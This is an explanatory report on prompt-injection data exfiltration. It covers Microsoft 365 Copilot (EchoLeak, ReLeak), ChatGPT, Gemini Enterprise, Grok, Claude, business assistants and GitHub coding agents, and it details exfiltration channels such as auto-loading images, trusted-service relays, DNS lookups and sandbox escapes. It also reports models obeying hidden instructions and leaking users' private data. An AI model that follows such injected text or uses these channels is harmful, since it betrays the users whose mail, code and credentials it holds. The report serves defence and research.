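# Evidence of data exfiltration by prompt injection across frontier models and vendors

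## What is data exfiltration by prompt injection, and what counts as proof?

Data exfiltration by prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. An attacker writes instructions into material that the software will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. The model follows those instructions instead of the user's, and the software sends private data somewhere the attacker can read it. The attacker needs no password, and the victim may have only asked for a summary of the day's mail. Researchers have demonstrated the attack against commercial chatbots and assistants since 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks in language-model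 applications for the third year running.

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It produces an answer by repeating this prediction many times. The text it works from is called its context. This consists of the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), the user's request, the conversation so far, and any document or search result that the application has added.

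On its own, a model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools to act with. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the harness carries out the action, such as running a search, opening a mailbox or sending a message, and adds the result to the model's context. A model that works through a task in this way is an agent. The company that trains the model is its developer, and the company that sells a product built on it is the vendor. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but many vendors pay to use another company's model.

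### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) places prompt injection in an old family of security flaws in which a machine runs data as if it were a command. Another is SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never executes the text.

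In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that language models do not distinguish commands from data internally and only predict the next token. He compares the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the flaw completely.

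Developers try to separate instructions from data by wrapping each part of the context in tags that mark its role (system, user, tool result) and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. *ASIDE* (2025), a paper on building the separation into the model itself, describes one way to check whether this training worked. The tester places an unrelated instruction once in the part of the input reserved for instructions and once in the part reserved for data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part.

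That test measures behaviour, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the cause inside the model in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical neutral text in different role tags and trained small classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was present. Then they took text written by real users, labelled it as tool output, and ran the classifiers on it. In four models, the internal signal still matched user text at 76 to 88%. The way the text sounded affected the signal much more than the label, which had little effect.

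Data theft was also more likely when the model registered a malicious command more strongly as user text. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, keeping the command constant and varying the text around it. The attack worked 2% of the time where the command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. The four models in the classifier study had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

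In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave OpenAI's older gpt-4o model a made-up secret and had it summarise web pages that contained injections disguised as routine steps of the task. The model leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials when its instructions included a rule against disclosing it and in 38.1% when they didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the attack worked by overcoming a refusal, removing the rule should have increased leaks by more. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the injected step as part of its task.

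### Direct and indirect injection

Preamble, an AI security company, privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and at first called it "command injection", according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). That September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3, asked to translate a passage, followed instructions in the passage instead. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He also pointed out that companies were already building products by joining users' text to their own instructions.

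*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) was an early systematic study of prompt injection on GPT-3. It distinguishes goal hijacking, which turns the model to a different task, from prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its instructions. Both are direct prompt injection, because the attacker types the prompt. Direct injection is a poor way to steal someone else's email, since the attacker is usually using their own account.

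In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the instructions. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that reach the model through content it retrieves, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. An attacker could leave the text on a public page for a search to find, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it, and the text could be invisible to a human reader. The threats they listed included a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, accesses its owner's data and emails the data out.

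### Five links from an email to a theft

Suppose Nora, an accountant, has an assistant that can read her mailbox, search her files and send messages. Every morning she asks it to summarise her new emails. One night an attacker sends her an email disguised as a supplier's newsletter, containing an injected request for a client's bank details.

The first step is *delivery*. The email has to get past the spam filter and into the assistant's context. If Nora's assistant only opens messages from her contacts, the attack fails at this step.

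The second link is *obedience*. The model has to follow the newsletter's instructions when it should only summarise them. Whether it does depends partly on chance, because the same model can respond differently to the same text at different times.

The assistant also needs *access*, meaning that the bank details must already be in its context or be retrievable with one of its tools. If the details are only in the client folder, an assistant that can open the inbox but not that folder can't leak them, even if the model follows the injected instructions.

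The fourth link is an *outbound channel*. Nora's assistant can send data out by email. Other applications can send it inside a web address, by fetching the address, loading a remote image from it or displaying it as a clickable link. Some of these channels need a click from the victim. Researchers call an attack zero-click when ordinary use of the product is enough.

The last step is *arrival*. The data must reach a place where the attacker can collect it, and it must be complete and readable. This step can fail if a network filter blocks the message after the assistant sends it, or if the model sends the wrong account number.

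Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduces the danger to three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In Nora's case, these correspond to access, delivery and the outbound channel. Willison leaves out obedience because he assumes that nobody can rule it out. He therefore advises against giving one agent all three capabilities, which is hard to follow for anyone who wants an email assistant, since a mailbox alone provides all three.

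The trifecta identifies where theft is possible but not how likely it is. Rahman and Kim's agent had all three capabilities, yet gpt-4o leaked data in none of 200 trials with plainly worded injections. When they reworded the same request as a routine technical step, two of the reworded versions succeeded in every trial.

### Neighbouring attacks

The meaning of "prompt injection" has shifted, and people often use the term for jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its developer's rules, for instance to obtain instructions for making a weapon. Willison (2024) wrote a post distinguishing the two. Willison later observed that a company that mistakes injection for jailbreaking sees it as a source of embarrassing chatbot answers and ignores the threat to its customers' files.

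Perez and Ribeiro call system-prompt extraction "prompt leaking". *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines the target of this attack as the application's initial instructions. Those instructions may be the vendor's trade secret, but extracting them does not expose users' private data, such as email. Training-data extraction is another attack, which tries to recover passages that the model memorised during training. Those passages are stored in the model and are the same for every customer, whereas exfiltration takes data that one user has put in the context or connected to the agent.

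SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list has separate entries for prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and hidden context exposure. The attack on Nora would fall under the first two, because it uses prompt injection to disclose sensitive information.

### Attack success rate

Most experiments report their results as an attack success rate:

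attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks tried

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. Both counts depend on how attempts and successes are defined. A success usually meant that the agent performed a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the harmful action was marking an urgent email as read so that its owner would miss a deadline, and no data left the mailbox.

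Rahman and Kim used a narrower definition of success. They ran each task twice, once with a clean page and once with a poisoned one, and recorded a success only if the agent kept the secret in the clean run and leaked it in the poisoned run. This excludes cases where the model would have leaked the secret without an attack. The definition of an attempt and the number of attempts the attacker gets can change the reported rate as much as the definition of success.

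### Four grades of evidence

Claims that a system "leaks data" rest on very different observations, which fall into four grades.

Grade 1 is a simulated leak, in which the model produces an action that would have sent the data out if the tools had been real. In Rahman and Kim's laboratory, the secret was a canary, a made-up value that unlocks nothing and is easy to recognise, and the tool for sending data only recorded what the model tried to send. Such a test establishes obedience under conditions that the researchers chose. They supply delivery and access themselves, and there is no arrival. They can repeat a trial hundreds of times and give different models the same task, which is hard to do with a live product. The conditions can favour the attacker. Contestants in the competition saw the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat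 the success rates as an upper bound on single-turn attacks rather than as real-world frequencies.

Grade 2 is a demonstrated leak, in which data leaves a real product and reaches a server the researcher controls. All five links worked at once, despite whatever protections the vendor had in place at the time. One success is enough, so a demonstration rarely shows how often the attack works. The "victim" is normally the researcher's own test account, whose settings may be more permissive than a typical customer's.

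A flaw reaches grade 3 when the vendor confirms it and changes the product. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, was reported by the security firm Aim Labs in January 2025 and reached this grade by June, when the fix was in place (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Confirmation largely rules out a mistake by the researcher, but it doesn't show that anyone used the flaw to steal data. The fix may also be narrow. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the dozens of cases Willison had collected by mid-2025, usually by blocking the outbound channel. After such a fix, the model could still obey injected text, and a new channel would make exfiltration possible again.

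Grade 4 is a documented theft, in which a criminal takes a real victim's data and records tie the loss to an injection. Only this grade proves that the attack has done harm outside research. It is also the hardest to obtain, because an agent that has followed an injection may still show its user a normal answer. OWASP (2026) tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for its 2026 list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would have fallen outside the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer clear cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried.

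### A model is not a product

A grade 1 result usually concerns a model, while grades 2 to 4 concern products. A product's vendor adds a system prompt, chooses which tools the agent gets, and often installs safeguards, such as classifiers that look for injections or filters that remove suspicious links. These safeguards can stop an attack that would have worked on the model alone, but they can also fail together, as in EchoLeak.

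Rahman and Kim tried some of their injections both through OpenAI's programming interface, where a developer reaches the model without the ChatGPT product around it, and in ChatGPT itself. Through the programming interface, gpt-4o leaked the canary in up to 100% of trials, depending on the wording. In ChatGPT they counted no leaks in 48 valid trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4%. They could not tell why the results differed. ChatGPT may have been running a different model, cleaning the web pages before the model read them, or using a classifier or a stricter system prompt. The two tests also differed in what they could detect. In ChatGPT a leak meant that the canary appeared in the reply, and they connected no email account or other service through which it could have left.

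## Which chat and office assistants have leaked private data to researchers?

Researchers have extracted private data from assistants sold by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and several makers of business software. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word and Teams. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, published the full attack chain in June 2025, including the versions that failed. Aim sold software for blocking such attacks, so it stood to gain from making the flaw sound serious, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

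### EchoLeak, one protection at a time

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it first searches the employee's work data and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searched those emails too.

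Microsoft ran incoming text through a classifier to catch injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the email to its human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia argues that such classifiers are hard to train because injections can be on any topic and in any tone or language, and good collections of real examples are scarce.

Copilot's search also had to find the email. It would find an email about one subject only when the employee asked about that subject, so the researchers wrote a long one covering many topics employees ask about, such as leave and onboarding. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved it for a range of questions, but doesn't say how often.

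Once the email was in the context, nothing separated a stranger's text from the company's own documents. The email included a request for the most sensitive information available, and GPT-4 picked it out. Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Willison thought the pattern was too old to need a name. Ravia argues that a narrower category might help with defence, because programmers built a specific defence against stack overflows, a type of memory attack, after distinguishing them from other overflows. The term does at least identify a rule that EchoLeak broke, which is that an outsider's email should not be able to call up internal data.

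Copilot could not send email on its own, so the researchers used a web address to carry the data out. Anything added to the end of an address shows up in the logs of the server that receives the request. Microsoft had foreseen this and used a filter to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing links. At this stage, the attack worked if the employee clicked the link.

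Aim Labs had Copilot put an image in its answer so that the user wouldn't have to click a link. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and the request contains the image's full address, including any data in it. Microsoft's filter had the same gap for images as for links.

The browser then blocked the request because the attacker's server wasn't on Microsoft's content security policy, a list of the sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The list had about thirty entries, mostly Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs searched them for a service that would fetch a second address when asked. One SharePoint service did, but only after the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did it with no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker.

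The email also told the model not to cite it as a source. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), reports that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Ravia writes that the chain could leak anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chat messages and documents Copilot had retrieved. That context holds only part of what the employee could open. Servers also commonly reject web addresses longer than several thousand characters, so one answer could leak a password or a page of notes, but not a whole mailbox.

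Reddy and Gujral worked from published material and did not rerun the attack, so their paper does not independently confirm it. Microsoft's response is better evidence that the flaw was real. By their timeline, Microsoft began partial repairs by April 2025 and completed a fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The changes reportedly included stripping certain links and images from outside content and adding an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Only that option addresses how Copilot mixes strangers' text with company data, and it makes Copilot less useful to people who work with outsiders.

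### The later attacks on Copilot

Varonis, a data-security company, aimed its Reprompt attack at Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. The attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a prompt, and clicking it had the same effect as typing the attacker's words. According to Varonis, whose account the Cloud Security Alliance republished, one click was enough to start the leak, which continued after the victim closed the chat. Because the attacker's server supplied all the instructions after the opening prompt, someone inspecting the link could not have told what data the attacker would ask for.

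Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. The researcher behind Reprompt then used a one-click attack, SearchLeak, against Copilot's Enterprise Search, and it worked despite the extra guardrails Microsoft promises business customers. The Next Web concludes from these cases that prompt injection makes old web flaws dangerous again. One such flaw is a server that will fetch any address an outsider gives it, as Teams did in EchoLeak.

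In August 2026 Varonis followed with CoSnitch, an attack that combined malicious links with false entries planted in Copilot's memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft patched this too on its own servers.

The EchoLeak email had to ask for "the most sensitive" information because the attacker could not see what data was there. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that gives the attacker a live connection to the chat once a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. The attacker can then send a prompt, read the reply and decide what to ask next. Lahav works for Rubrik, which sells data-protection software. In the demonstration, Rubrik's researchers read the victim's Microsoft 365 data one prompt at a time.

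The newest case is ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026) published the research in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026 for Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs and now owned by the security company Cato Networks. Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft privately and published after Microsoft had fixed them. It knows of no use by criminals, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) also notes. Two days after publication, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported ReLeak under a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but no criminal campaign has come to light.

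All three ReLeak attacks start, like EchoLeak, with an email that the victim never has to open. They differ in how the data gets out, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains:

- **Image.** Copilot put confidential data in the address of an image. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service fetched it and so passed the data to the attacker's server.
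- **Generated file.** Copilot saved an Office document or PDF containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background processing later opened the file and followed the link.
- **Code.** Copilot can run Python programs in a sandbox, a closed environment that Microsoft had meant to cut off from the network. The researchers got around the restriction, and the program sent the data straight out.

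Cato sent its reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft closed the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Copilot's classifier stopped none of the three attacks. Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection against these attacks, but the dates support at least part of its complaint, because more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, an email from a stranger could still make Copilot send an image request through a Microsoft service.

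### ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude

In September 2025, the network-security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends several minutes gathering material for a report. The flaw affected users who had connected Deep Research to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions made the agent collect personal details from the mailbox, add them to a web address, and open that address. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so a filter on the victim's browser or the employer's network would not have detected it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw in August.

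OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering the web addresses it was given, which kept it from adding a password to the end of an address. Radware soon found a way around this protection. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* describes how Radware conveyed data through which of the attacker's ready-made addresses ChatGPT opened. The protection did not block these addresses because ChatGPT opened them unaltered. The method carries little data at a time, but enough for a name or a password.

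Radware's ZombieAgent attack worked through ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to outside accounts such as Gmail, GitHub and the project tracker Jira. In one version, the user only had to ask for a summary of unread emails. In another, the user shared a poisoned file, and ChatGPT saved the attacker's rule in its long-term memory. It then followed the rule in every later conversation, so the leak continued. Radware also described a version that collects addresses from the victim's inbox so the attacker can email the same injection to those people. Radware reported the flaws in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed these routes on 16 December.

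In December 2025 Noma Security, which sells security for AI systems, disclosed GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise that closely resembles EchoLeak. Companies use Gemini Enterprise to search their employees' email, calendars and documents with a Gemini model. The attacker put instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. When any employee later ran an ordinary search that brought up that item, the assistant gathered other company data and put it in the address of an image, which the browser then requested. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise retrieves and processes content, and separated it from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness.

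Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack that made xAI's chatbot send a user's chat history to an attacker, with no click and no warning. The attack began when the user asked Grok to summarize a web page containing instructions in a form that input filters could not read. Grok recovered the instructions with its own code tool and followed them. Adversa AI, which sells security products for AI agents, argues that a model is more likely to act on the output of its own code than on text from a stranger's page. Adversa AI told xAI about the flaw in June 2026 and could still reproduce the leak on 19 August. xAI had not fixed the flaw when Adversa AI published it.

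Adversa AI used the same technique to jailbreak Gemini, but no user's data left the product, so the result does not allow a comparison of Grok and Gemini on data theft. Adversa AI also reported that its success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply since June.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious document could make Claude save a user's recent conversations to a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account through the file interface in Anthropic's API. Claude can run code in a sandbox, and in October 2025 its default network setting let that code reach a short list of approved sites. Most were sources of software packages, but the list also included Anthropic's API. An upload can carry a whole file, which is far more data than fits in a web address.

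Anthropic's documentation had already warned that network access could expose data, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if necessary, which is hard to do for someone who has handed over a task in order to work on something else. The route was still open in January 2026, when PromptArmor, a company that sells AI risk assessments, used it to take files from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

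### Business assistants built on other companies' models

Researchers have found the same weaknesses in the assistants that business-software vendors add to their products. In August 2024 PromptArmor showed that a message in a public Slack channel could make Slack AI present a link containing a secret from someone else's private channel. The attack worked only if the victim clicked the link. Slack issued a patch the same month. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, the assistant in Jira and in Confluence, a shared document system. A poisoned file made Rovo add tickets and documents to a web address and open it. The attack worked even when the organisation had turned off web search, because that setting did not disable the tool for opening pages. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and published more than two months later,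 when Rovo was still vulnerable. Zenity Labs' SalesBleed attack on Salesforce's Agentforce needed no file from the victim. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the attacker filled in a public contact form for potential customers on a company's website. When an Agentforce agent later processed the entry, it leaked other customers' names and the sizes of their deals. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told Salesforce in June 2026, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

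### The cases side by side

The table gives the main cases in order of publication. Where the model's developer is unknown, the finding applies only to the vendor's product.

| Product and attack | Model developer | Published | Data reached | Outbound channel | Clicks needed | Vendor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Not identified | August 2024 | Secrets in private channels | Link in the answer | One | August 2024 |
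| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | OpenAI | June 2025 | Anything in Copilot's context | Image, relayed by Teams | None | May 2025 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) | OpenAI | September 2025 | Gmail | Web request from OpenAI's servers | None | August 2025 |
| Claude (file interface) | Anthropic | October 2025 | Recent chats | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | None, but the user must open the attacker's file | Still open in January 2026 |
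| Gemini Enterprise (GeminiJack) | Google | December 2025 | Email, calendar, documents | Image | None | Before publication |
| ChatGPT connectors (ZombieAgent) | OpenAI | January 2026 | Connected accounts | Ready-made web addresses | None by email; one to share a file | 16 December 2025 |
| Copilot Personal (Reprompt) | Not identified | January 2026 | Personal data | Exchange with the attacker's server | One | January 2026 |
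| Atlassian Rovo | Not identified | Mid-2026 | Jira tickets, Confluence documents | Tool for opening web pages | None, but the user uploads a file | None at publication |
| Grok | xAI | August 2026 | Chat history | Tool with internet access | None, but the user must choose the page | None by 19 August 2026 |
| Agentforce (SalesBleed) | Not identified | September 2026 | Customer records | Domain-name lookup | None | 18 August 2026 |
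| Microsoft 365 Copilot (ReLeak) | Not identified | December 2026 | Confidential work data | Image relayed by Bing; generated file; code sandbox | None | September to November 2026 |

"Zero-click" covers two kinds of attack. In EchoLeak, GeminiJack, SalesBleed and ReLeak, the attacker sends something to the target organisation and waits for an employee to use the assistant as usual. In the Grok and Claude attacks, the user has to point the assistant at the attacker's page or file, so the attacker must get them to do that, for instance by getting the page into search results. An attack that arrives by email is the greater danger to a company with valuable data because it can be aimed at a chosen person.

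### Which exits recur

Data most often leaks through images that load automatically. Assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and a chat window that displays Markdown will often fetch any image the notation refers to. EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ReLeak all used such images, and PromptArmor found that Rovo displayed them too. PromptArmor also cites five image leaks it had reported earlier, in products from OpenAI, Superhuman, Hugging Face and Writer. By June 2025 Willison had seen links or images used to leak data in about a dozen products.

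ChatGPT and Rovo have also leaked data through tools that open web pages. Assistants need these tools to do research, so vendors can't remove them. Vendors can restrict which addresses the tools will open, as OpenAI did before the ZombieAgent attack. Rovo did not restrict addresses that its agent had made up itself.

Several vendors had limited outbound traffic to services they trusted, but attackers sent the data out through those services. They used Teams as a relay in EchoLeak and Bing in ReLeak, and they sent data from Claude through Anthropic's own interface. A list of approved services controls only the first place a request goes, so it gives no protection if that service forwards the request or the attacker can open an account there.

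SalesBleed sent data out through a less visible channel, lookups in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name, and the query can travel to a server that the name's owner controls. If the name contains stolen data, the lookup alone delivers the data to that server. The attack evaded a control that Salesforce used to remove untrusted links from its agents' output.

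These cases can't be used to rank the vendors. Microsoft has the most, but most of those come from two research teams, Aim Labs (now Cato AI Labs) and Varonis, which studied Copilot repeatedly. Copilot is also an obvious target because it is widely used. Reddy and Gujral report that it was in more than 10,000 businesses by mid-2024. A product with no published leak may be safer, or researchers may have spent less time on it.

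## How have coding and browser agents been made to leak?

Researchers have made coding agents publish private source code and reveal the keys of the projects they worked on. They have also made a browser agent post a login code from a victim's email on a public website. These agents have access to more than a chat assistant does. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, runs on a programmer's computer or on a server that builds and tests software. It can open source code and often other files on the machine, including stored passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to paid services. A browser agent works in a browser where its user is already logged in to an email account, a bank or an employer's systems, so it needs no password.

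These agents also have many ways to send data out during ordinary work. A coding agent has to download packages, call web services and publish changes, as a programmer does, and a browser agent can type text into almost any form. A chat vendor can turn off images without losing much, but a coding agent is not much use if it can't publish code.

An agent can leak data because the model follows instructions in a stranger's text, because the harness presents that text as part of the task or supplies tools the task doesn't need, or because the permissions cover data unrelated to the task. Often more than one of these fails. The fix depends on which failed, since a developer can train a model to resist injections, but that training doesn't limit the access given by a password that opens every repository a company owns.

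### From a public issue to a private repository

Many programmers keep their code on GitHub, in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can report a bug in a public repository by filing an issue, or propose a change by opening a pull request. Coding agents routinely read issues and pull requests, so an attacker can deliver an injection without getting past a spam filter.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through GitHub's official connector, which lets an agent read and change its user's repositories. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for such connectors.) Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a small game and several private ones. The researchers put an injection in a new issue on the public repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they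 asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could see it. The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The Claude Desktop app asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The attack works only if the user does that or approves requests without reading them.

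Claude obeyed the injection, but the permissions were the main cause of the leak, because a single login covered both the repository that strangers could write to and the ones they were not supposed to see. Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one connector supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this leak whatever the model did. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the connector's code, so GitHub could not fix the problem alone. It also says the attack works on any agent that uses the connector, with any model, though its experiments focused on Claude Desktop.

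GitHub (2025) later made the connector scan data passing to and from public repositories for passwords and keys. This scan can catch a leaked key, but it isn't designed to recognise a salary. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) described the same weakness in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. Hidden text could make a coding agent fetch sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

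### CamoLeak

GitHub's Copilot Chat answers questions about code on the GitHub website. In June 2025, a researcher at Legit Security, a software-security vendor, put a prompt injection in a pull request's description, inside a comment that GitHub does not display. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that when a different user asked Copilot about the pull request, Copilot followed the hidden text. Because Copilot had that user's permissions, it could open private repositories that the attacker could not.

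GitHub's pages load images only from GitHub's own servers. To show an outside image, they use a relay called Camo, which fetches the image only if GitHub has signed its address, so no one can add stolen data to the address later. A researcher got around this by preparing signed addresses in advance and encoding the data in the choice and order of the images Copilot displayed. In the demonstration, Copilot leaked the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. The researcher also had it search the victim's code for a cloud-service key and send out the result.

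GitHub had turned off images in Copilot Chat by 14 August 2025, which fixed the flaw. The findings became public on 8 October, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor. The OECD classed CamoLeak as an incident that had led directly to harm, but Legit Security reported only a demonstration.

The model failed here by following instructions in a comment that human readers couldn't see. The harness also failed, as in EchoLeak, by allowing requests through a relay that forwarded them to an outsider. Turning off images fixed only the relay problem. It does not stop a hidden comment from changing Copilot's answers, and the researcher had also used one to make Copilot recommend a malicious package.

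### One pattern against three vendors' agents

Software teams also run coding agents with nobody watching. GitHub Actions starts a job on a temporary computer, called a runner, whenever something happens in a repository, such as a new pull request. Teams use these jobs to run agents that review changes or answer issues. The job often has access to credentials, such as the key the team uses to access and pay for the model, and a token (a password for programs) that lets the agent edit the repository.

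In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan called it Comment and Control because the attacker uses GitHub comments and similar features both to send the instructions and to receive the credentials, so no server is needed. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the source for most of the details in the table, reports that all three vendors confirmed the findings.

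| Agent | Where the injection was | What started the agent | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | The pull request itself | Credentials, in a posted security finding or the job's log | Blocked one tool |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title and comments of an issue | The issue or comment itself | Gemini API key, in a public comment | Added warnings to the system prompt |
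| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden comment in an issue | A person assigning the issue to Copilot | Credentials, through GitHub itself | Called it a known limitation of the design |

Two of the three attacks needed no action by the victim. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* contrasts this with ordinary indirect injection, where the attacker has to wait for someone to ask the agent about the poisoned text.

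Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster republished, shows that much of the Anthropic case resulted from flaws in the harness. The harness copied the pull request's title into the model's prompt without checking it, put no limits on the agent's tools, and passed the job's credentials to the agent. An agent does not need to run arbitrary commands with access to the project's credentials in order to review code.

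GitHub's agent was harder to attack. Besides the defences in the model and its prompt, GitHub had added a filter to keep credentials away from the agent, a scanner to catch them on the way out and a network firewall. Guan got past all of these. The firewall did little to stop the attack because the data left through GitHub, which the agent needs to reach to do its job.

Comment and Control is the closest thing to a test of one attack on several vendors' real products, and it shows that credentials could be taken from all three agents. It doesn't show which agent was safest, because Guan used different wording and a different entry point for each. The number of exposed projects is also uncertain. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* (2026) notes that GitHub by default withholds credentials from some jobs started by an outsider's pull request, so the pull-request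 version of the attack endangers only projects whose jobs still receive credentials.

The fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different wording. Guan had not tried a full bypass after Anthropic's change.

Elad Meged of Novee Security extended this line of work to OpenAI in August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference. Meged attacked agents in the vendors' own GitHub repositories, running with default settings, through a single issue that any outsider could have filed. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, gives the results for each:

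- **Claude Code.** The issue let the attacker run commands on the runner, read any file and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic issued several patches. SC Media reports that a later flaw let data out in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.
- **Gemini CLI.** Meged bypassed the restrictions on which commands the agent could run and took credentials that could have let an attacker tamper with software other people download. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score and changed what the tool trusts when no person is present.
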